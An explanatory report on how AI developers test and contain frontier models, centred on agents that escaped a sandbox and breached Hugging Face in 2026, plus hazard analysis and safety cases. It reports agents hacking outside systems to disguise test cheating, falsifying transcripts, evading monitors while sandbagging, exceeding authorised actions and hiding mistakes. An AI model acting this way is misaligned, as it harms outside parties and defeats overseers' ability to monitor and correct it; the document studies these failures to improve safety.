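A test can easily understate what a model can do. Outsiders may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. Refusals can also hide ability. On one biology test of 60 questions, Astra scored 63%, below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning sign for High ability. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

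Models also improve between tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ability becomes dangerous at 100 points and grows by 4 points a month during training. The developer tests for it every three months, and the test understates true ability by 10 points.

| Month | True ability | Test score | Verdict without a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 85 | Below the threshold |
| 3 | 107 | 97 | Below the threshold |
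| 6 | 119 | 109 | Above the threshold |

The model crosses the threshold after (100 − 95)/4 = 1.25 months. When the developer tests it at month 3, the score is still below 100, so the dangerous ability goes unnoticed until the test at month 6, almost five months after it appeared. More frequent tests would help, but even daily tests would not reveal the ability until month 3.75, when the score reached 100.

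To avoid this, the developer can act at a lower score:

*A* = *T* − *u* − *gt*

Here *T* is the threshold, *u* is the amount by which the test understates ability, *g* is the monthly growth and *t* is the number of months between tests. In the example, *A* = 100 − 10 − (4 × 3) = 78. The first score of 85 would already have triggered the alarm. If the safeguards take two months to build, the developer needs to start building them when the score reaches 70.

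Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability had a similar effect, since the company began strengthening Astra's safeguards 25 days before it made the designation.

Nobody knows *u* or *g* exactly. If growth doubled to 8 points a month, the alarm in the example would have to sound at 66. But a very wide margin would delay models that never become dangerous. Even the original alarm would go off for a model that scored 79 and then stopped improving, although its true ability would be only 89.

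### Models that recognise a test

A margin protects against an error of roughly known size, but the error could be much larger if a model can tell it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

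Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor flagged nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it hides abilities without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model did try to sandbag covertly.

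Under its framework, OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability, but staff would first have to suspect it. Undetected sandbagging matters most for negative findings. A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the model may have underperformed deliberately or the testers may have used a poor method. These problems therefore cast less doubt on OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity than on its finding that Astra has not reached High in speeding up AI research.

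Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs with rules that did not mention the internet, Astra attacked external software projects. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it believed no one could get hurt. This possibility did not reassure the institute, because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

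### Tests based on single prompts

A developer has to test the safeguards as well as the ability. In a paper of 13 November 2026, reported by Business Standard, Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests that measure how often a model refuses. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and grant it after several follow-up questions. In Anthropic's example, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to deceive. A high refusal rate can also conceal harmful refusals, since a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all may leave someone without the help they need.

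Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which another AI model plays the user and adapts to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This is a more demanding standard than it may appear. If a model withstands each attempt 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, it will withstand 100 of them with a probability of only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

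OpenAI already ran tests of this kind on Astra. Automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the permitted attempts. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models. Anthropic's criticism therefore applies mainly to older tests. A harder problem is that the automated judges scoring these conversations can overlook harmful information or prefer longer answers. In one comparison, Anthropic had a model judge research proposals on AI safety, and its judgments matched those of experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

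### Developers as their own judges

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company therefore sets the threshold, chooses the tests, decides whether a model has crossed it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It also earns money when it releases the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis and that it tries to balance safety with innovation.

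OpenAI gave Astra a rating that restricted a valuable product, even though Irregular's results might have supported a more convenient one. This suggests that the company did not simply adjust the threshold to suit its business. But two days later, it released the model based on its own judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk. OpenAI set no number for "sufficiently", so outsiders cannot check whether it met its standard.

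The developers reply that they also invite outside tests, and OpenAI published unfavourable findings from several testers in Astra's system card. But these testers depended on the company for time and access. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests of how well people can monitor Astra, and OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it considers this warranted, available and feasible. Regulators could improve on this by setting a minimum testing period and letting testers publish without the developer's approval.

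### Risks that nobody listed

A threshold also offers no protection against a danger that its designers left out. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, arguing that many of these risks had to be dealt with by society as a whole and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because a risk may need a response from both society and the company. Google DeepMind does have a critical level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI includes manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but calls its approach exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

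OpenAI's criteria for tracking exclude some harms. A danger that nobody can yet measure does not qualify, however serious it may be. Neither does a harm that is gradual and reparable, such as chatbots giving slightly worse medical advice to millions of patients. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms through other policies. It also keeps a second list of abilities, including sandbagging and resisting shutdown, that it studies without formal thresholds. Its document for regulators sets a much lower bar for severity, covering single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

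Some protections work even if nobody has identified the dangerous ability in advance. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes keeping models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely during internal deployment. A sandbox can contain harms its designers never thought of, as long as the model cannot get out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026 did not run on Astra, and OpenAI had not rated any model before Astra as Critical.

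## Accidents during testing: the breaches of 2026

OpenAI was taking a safety precaution when its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July 2026. (An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a long task without a person directing each step.) OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software so that it could choose suitable safeguards. Nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the breach was an accident, although a person who did the same things on purpose would probably have committed a crime. Over the following months, it emerged that Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also had accidents during tests.

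### What OpenAI was testing

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and has to turn the weakness into a working attack. To prove it has succeeded, the agent retrieves a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to release. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July that the models' refusals were also reduced.

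That left the sandbox as the main protection. The agents had no direct access to the internet and could install software only through a shared internal service. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone.

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. ExploitGym's designers unintentionally included some tasks in which the weakness cannot be turned into an attack, so an agent could pass those tasks only by cheating.

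### From a note to a breach

The behaviour began in training, two months before the breach. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared service, asking whether another agent could upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, until the service became a message board. Some agents also left their sandboxes and reached the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
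|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first note |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. Staff repair it, which clears the message board |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents get online again and start a new board |
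| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board.

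The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and similar credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied a small amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI said at first that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' messages and written reasoning and concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended weakness. They spent days looking for a way to make their cheating appear legitimate.

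OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could have submitted the flag and passed without attacking anyone.

Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then discussed the goal of finding a solution. Another saw the messages about Hugging Face, called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the board, which it took as permission.

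Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Although the unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test, they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Compared with a task that some model had solved, an unsolved one was therefore

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. This does not prove that impossibility alone drove the agents to cheat, because unsolved tasks also kept them working for longer, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board.

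Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. Some completed their tasks this way and earned a reward, which made them more likely to try it again.

The outside investigation is the best evidence about what the agents did, but it has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to analyse them. About 7% of the transcripts contained passages that the agents under investigation had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential details and set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the safeguards and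 the company's own response. The public has mainly OpenAI's account of those subjects.

### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had an AI system that looked for suspicious patterns in security records. They then tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused. Those models' safeguards, which were meant to prevent misuse, hindered the victims of an accident because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own computers, where nobody else could restrict it.

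On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had already revoked credentials because of the breach, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

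OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It later paused some of its training and set new conditions for continuing, which caused considerable delays.

It isn't clear that any law required OpenAI to report the breach. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, Mackenzie Arnold says it seemingly would not count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. Transformer also describes an earlier case in which an unreleased OpenAI model got onto the internet and published its test results against instructions. OpenAI apparently waited at least ten weeks to tell the public. Immediate disclosure would have given other developers a reason to check their own tests before July.

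### Containment that failed and containment that was never there

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to look through its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

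The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 had to attack an invented company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and in one or more of them reached several hundred rows of its data. It eventually recognised each time that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
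- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The false instruction and the open connection support this view for much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the company was real. The newest model behaved best, but three different accidents are too few to establish a trend.

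Irregular worked for several developers. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026), the firm's spokesperson told the BBC that an accident involving a Meta model came from the same problem as Anthropic's. OpenAI also attributed some incidents to a misconfiguration at Irregular. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May during one of the firm's tests, according to a report that Willison links to. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several protections that seem independent. The Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own environment, though ITPro suggests that Irregular's was behind every incident known at the time.

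Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) summarises a statement in which Irregular insisted that its case "wasn't a sandbox escape". The distinction is fair, but the models still entered companies' systems. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) also argues against treating the accidents as one repeated failure.

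| Incident | Internet access that the testers intended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | None | Agents defeated the controls |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Restricted | An agent got past a filter |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi model | Approved addresses only | The list of approved addresses was too generous |
| Tests at Irregular by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | None, in Anthropic's account | The connection was open by mistake |
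| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | Full access, on purpose | Agents did things the testers had not sanctioned |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke through the barrier around them. The developers who used Irregular believed they had a barrier too, but somebody had left the sandbox open. A stronger sandbox would not have helped them if it had also been left open, so they needed to test the connection before starting by trying to reach the internet from inside.

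The UK AI Security Institute had chosen to leave internet access on. Realistic tests sometimes need it because an attacker would have it too. When no barrier keeps the agent from reaching outside systems, safety depends on telling it which systems are off limits, watching what it does and stopping it quickly when necessary.

Accidents of this kind can also go unnoticed for months. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January, but Anthropic's July review missed this fourth incident. The company discovered it in August, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. Two of the three organisations in the original cases had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

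### Failure mode and effects analysis

Hazard analysis could help developers find such faults before a test. In one method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which began with military equipment in the 1940s, engineers list each part of a system, how it could fail and what would follow. They then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), likelihood (*O*, for occurrence) and difficulty of detection (*D*). The product of the three is the risk priority number:

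RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

A high detection rating means that people would probably not notice the failure in time. For a sandbox used to test hacking ability, part of the analysis might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Part | Possible failure | Effect | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | Somebody leaves the connection open | The agent attacks a real company | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
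| Test task | No legitimate solution exists | The agent looks for ways to cheat | 5 | 8 | 6 | 240 |
| Shared software service | Agents use it to communicate or get online | Agents combine their discoveries | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Instructions | They do not name the permitted targets | The agent mistakes a real system for part of the test | 8 | 6 | 3 | 144 |
| Alert system | Staff receive an alert but let the run continue | An attack goes on for days | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |

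The network block is the first priority. An automatic check before every run would make an open connection much easier to notice. If the check lowered the detection rating from 7 to 2, the risk priority number would fall from 252 to 72. Anthropic mentions this check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

Multiplying the ratings makes the ranking look more exact than it is. A severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, since the ratings express only an order. In this table, an ignored alert ranks below an impossible task, though ignoring an alert has a much worse effect. Such results caused car makers enough trouble that their joint 2019 handbook replaced the product with a table in which severity comes first.

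Likelihood is also difficult to rate for rare events that have many chances to occur. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a developer carried out 10,000 more runs with the same independent risk in each, the chance of at least one accident would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

The true chance could be higher or lower. Four of the six runs used the same scenario, so they were not independent, and a single change in the set-up could alter the rate. But the calculation shows why a failure that almost never happens in a single run can still deserve a high rating.

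Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works best when a single part fails, but the Hugging Face breach depended on a combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents, a shared service and a lack of monitoring. An analyst who looked only at the shared service would have asked whether it delivered software correctly, which it usually did.

### STPA: looking for unsafe decisions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the decisions that keep a system safe. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as damage to an outside company. Next they diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, and finally what could lead a sensible person or a working machine to take an unsafe action.

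One important control action in a test is the order to stop it. STPA considers four ways in which such an order could be unsafe:

| Problem | Question about stopping a test |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | Could staff see an alert and decide that the run may continue? |
| The order itself does harm | Could a shutdown erase the records needed to understand what happened? |
| The order comes at the wrong time | Could an agent reach an outside system before anyone reads the alert? |
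| The stop is too short or too long | Could staff restart the test before they know the cause? |

Three of these happened at OpenAI. Staff let the run continue on 27 June. In early July they repaired the damaged service and resumed testing without understanding the message board. By the time they stopped the test on 20 July, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

In the last step of STPA, analysts ask why these decisions seemed reasonable. The people who handled the July outage treated it as a case of a damaged service, so their repairs made sense to them. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand what this meant. Analysts studying the control diagram might have noticed that nothing ensured one team's information would reach the other. They could also have asked Anthropic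 and Irregular which of them was responsible for confirming that the internet was off.

Such a table is easy to fill in after an accident, when everybody knows which answers matter. Hindsight affects the questions less, because analysts using STPA ask the same four about every control action. An analyst who had never heard of Hugging Face would still have asked what happens if staff ignore an alert, but would have asked many other questions too and might not have given this one priority.

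### Trials of these methods on AI systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods, FMEA and STPA, to image generators at three stages: preparing data, combining the generator with other models, and using the finished product. They found technical faults as well as social and ethical risks, many of which came from interactions between models, users and development teams. A test of the model alone would not have examined those interactions. Likewise, in the accidents of 2026, no test of a model's hacking ability would have revealed a misunderstanding between two companies.

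Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, dealt more directly with containment. He applied STPA to a published safety argument about an AI agent working inside a company, listing control actions that could become unsafe and tracing possible causes for some of them. He concluded that the method could find causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

Both trials show that the methods identify relevant hazards, but not how many they miss, because the researchers did not follow a set of systems and compare their lists with later accidents. Mylius also examined only some of the unsafe actions in detail. In a better trial, several teams would receive the plan of a test environment and a randomly assigned method, and other experts would then attack the environment. The share of successful attacks that each team had anticipated would measure its foresight.

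Speed may be a greater obstacle than the methods themselves. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, also from 2023, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry. They concluded that FMEA and STPA could usefully structure risk assessments but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after opening an investigation into the July outage, which left little time for a new analysis.

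### What people could have foreseen

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A fair judgement should therefore depend on whether warnings from before the accident pointed to a particular safeguard.

By that standard, the open connections at Irregular were clearly foreseeable. People often misconfigure networks, and checking a connection requires no theory about how AI behaves. The check also takes little effort, so it would have been worth making even if an accident had seemed unlikely.

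Parts of the Hugging Face breach were also foreseeable. Amodei and colleagues had described reward hacking ten years earlier, though their example of a robot that disables its own vision did not suggest that outside companies needed protection. A closer precedent appeared in OpenAI's own September 2024 system card for its o1 model, which described a hacking challenge that would not start because of a bug. The model explored the test's infrastructure, found a misconfigured setting and used it to obtain the answer. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless, but noted that the model had gained extra access when its original goal proved impossible.

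METR's *Frontier Risk Report* added more evidence in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. By then, developers had good reason to remove impossible tasks, or at least to let agents report them without penalty. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

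The purpose of the test was also a reason for caution. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could break through software protections, so it could not safely rely on a software barrier that would hold only if they could not. This reasoning does not depend on knowing what happened in July. It supports using a second, independent barrier and close monitoring for any test of hacking ability, especially when the model has been made less likely to refuse.

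The scale of the cooperation was much harder to predict. Neither the robot of 2016 nor the o1 incident suggested that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would form an organisation and divide the work among themselves. OpenAI did have internal signs of this from May onwards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some of them and failed to act on others.

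That criticism is strongest for early July. By then, staff had found that agents had taken control of the shared service, and a second alert had followed the first. The decision on 27 June is harder to judge because a test of hacking ability produces suspicious activity by design, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If nearly all of them did, the decision by the staff on duty may have been reasonable despite the bad outcome.

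Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. The company had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted after an accident will do well on that accident, so it is better to test it on a different one.

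OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in this test. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven would have remained instead of 700. Even one could have done damage, and if the agents still had a message board, one agent's discovery could help all the others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

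OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped the run. The failure was foreseeable, because OpenAI had warned in August against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

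## Safety cases: requiring evidence before a training run continues

On 28 September 2026, eight days after that escape, OpenAI proposed that developers justify a training run in writing before they continue it. It made the proposal in guidelines for reinforcement learning (RL), the part of training in which a model earns rewards for the results of its actions. The title of OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests that the company hopes these written justifications will one day amount to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting.

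A capability threshold sets the point at which a developer needs safeguards. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why those safeguards are good enough, a question OpenAI had left to its own judgement when it released Astra.

### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The aerospace and car industries also use them, as do people responsible for healthcare and high-rise buildings. A regulator sets a goal and asks the operator to show that its design meets it. Instead of following a rule that prescribes the thickness of a reactor wall, for example, the operator has to explain why the wall it designed for a particular site would contain a leak there.

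Operators start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until they retire the system. Tests are only one part of it. Aircraft engineers check whether propellers survive bird strikes, but Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development. Test flights without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe.

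*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on using the method for AI, argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Development includes design, training and adding safeguards, so the argument applies at the research stage.

A safety case begins with a claim and the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. The writer then divides the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports it. Finally, the writer looks for what engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that could each defeat the argument if justified.

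### A safety case for one training run

Suppose a developer is using RL to teach a model to repair software and wants to continue training for two more weeks. In its safety case, the developer claims that continuing will be acceptably safe for people outside the company. The case covers only one model, a list of 50,000 training tasks and a closed environment without internet access. Letting staff use the model afterwards would need a separate case.

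With invented evidence, the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most one task in 1,000 rewards cheating | Reviewers checked 600 tasks at random and found no fault | Are 600 enough, and would reviewers recognise a fault? |
| The model cannot reach outside systems | An earlier version of the model tried to get out and failed | Has the model become more capable since? |
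| Staff would notice an attempt | The monitor caught 98 of 100 staged attempts | Would a real attempt be harder to spot? |
| Staff would stop the run before anyone came to harm | Staff stopped it within five minutes in ten drills | Would they be as quick at night? |

The evidence does not yet support the first sub-claim. If a share *p* of the tasks is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.001, reviewers would need

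*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

checks without finding a fault. After 600, they can only be confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the tasks are faulty, so there could still be nearly 250 faulty tasks on the list.

Reviewers could check another 2,400 tasks. If the developer does not want to wait, it could train only on the 600 tasks already checked. It could also accept a weaker limit, but someone would have to write down why that limit was acceptable. Without the written case, a manager might have heard only that reviewers found no faults, and taken this as permission to continue.

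The other doubt about this sub-claim is that reviewers may miss faulty tasks. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym show that even careful people can do this. The developer could test for it separately by planting some faulty tasks and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 80%, the number of checks needed rises to about 3,740.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI grouped its guidelines under three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

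Many of the technical safeguards concern what the model learns. To avoid rewarding models for cheating, OpenAI recommends that AI agents and human reviewers look for faulty tasks in the training data. Graders, the programs that score a model's work, should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, but they should not have access to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave the plan out, and staff would then lose one of their best ways of noticing the cheating.

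OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits that would block the run if exceeded. This requirement could be hard to meet for Astra, which often recognised tests.

Containment is meant to keep a model's bad decisions from affecting anyone outside. OpenAI recommends having versions of the model in training try to defeat the barriers, after an analysis of whether that is safe, so that staff can repair any weaknesses this reveals. This makes sense because the barriers have to hold against the current model, and last year's model may have been much less capable.

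The operational measures include a live monitor designed to miss as little as possible, an urgent alert for the person on call, and an automatic pause of the affected run. After an alert like the one in June, the run would stay paused unless someone decided to restart it, so a hurried or mistaken judgement would do less damage.

To support investigations, OpenAI recommends storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later. An agent could still write something false in the original record.

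On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can ask for an investigation and request that the company publish the result, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. One of the first six reports described a training run in which GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries of its work to cover up mistakes.

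The procedure responds to a record of late disclosure. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them. Its officials knew, for example, that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but chose not to tell the public. OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. A safety case for the next run would still need to mention such an episode, because even a harmless escape is evidence about how well the barrier works.

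### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

On 18 November, OpenAI described how it manages risk before and after release. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. The fullest secondary account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections | Checks before this stage |
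|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in a closed environment | Containment and monitoring | For RL runs, the documents proposed in September |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by employees, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model |
| External deployment | Use by customers | Alignment, filters, investigation of suspicious users | More safety tests, including outside tests of the most capable models |

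(Alignment is the effort to make a model act as its developer intends.)

During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. The model has not finished its safety training, and it takes a vast number of actions that no person checks one by one. Researchers may also use it on a larger scale than customers do. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

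OpenAI therefore considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, which gives an agent that makes a bad decision fewer ways to reach a stranger's computer. But many customers want models that can use the web, so developers have to teach this skill without giving the model live access during training. Moving a model to internal deployment removes much of this protection at once, and OpenAI calls this move a major change in risk.

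OpenAI monitors all frontier models during research and internal deployment to catch what containment and alignment have failed to prevent. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company estimated in August that this monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The estimate excludes the engineering work to make research environments more secure, which caused significant costs and delays.

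Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the escape of 20 September, the monitor detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do, stopping the output faster would have saved little time. In the invented case above, this delay would be strong evidence against the fourth sub-claim.

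### What OpenAI does and what it hopes to do

In September, OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required" and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has studied. It was still working on a framework to turn the recommendations into rules.

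By November, OpenAI said it had already introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also describes training without live internet access and the review before each stage as current practice. Some documents evidently exist, since the company has agreed to show safety case material to an outside assessor.

It is less clear how strict the reviews are. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, "may" review the company's decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, which leaves open how often it does. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was sometimes dishonest about its actions and went beyond what users had authorised, which suggests that the company did not ignore its own evidence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the September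 guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

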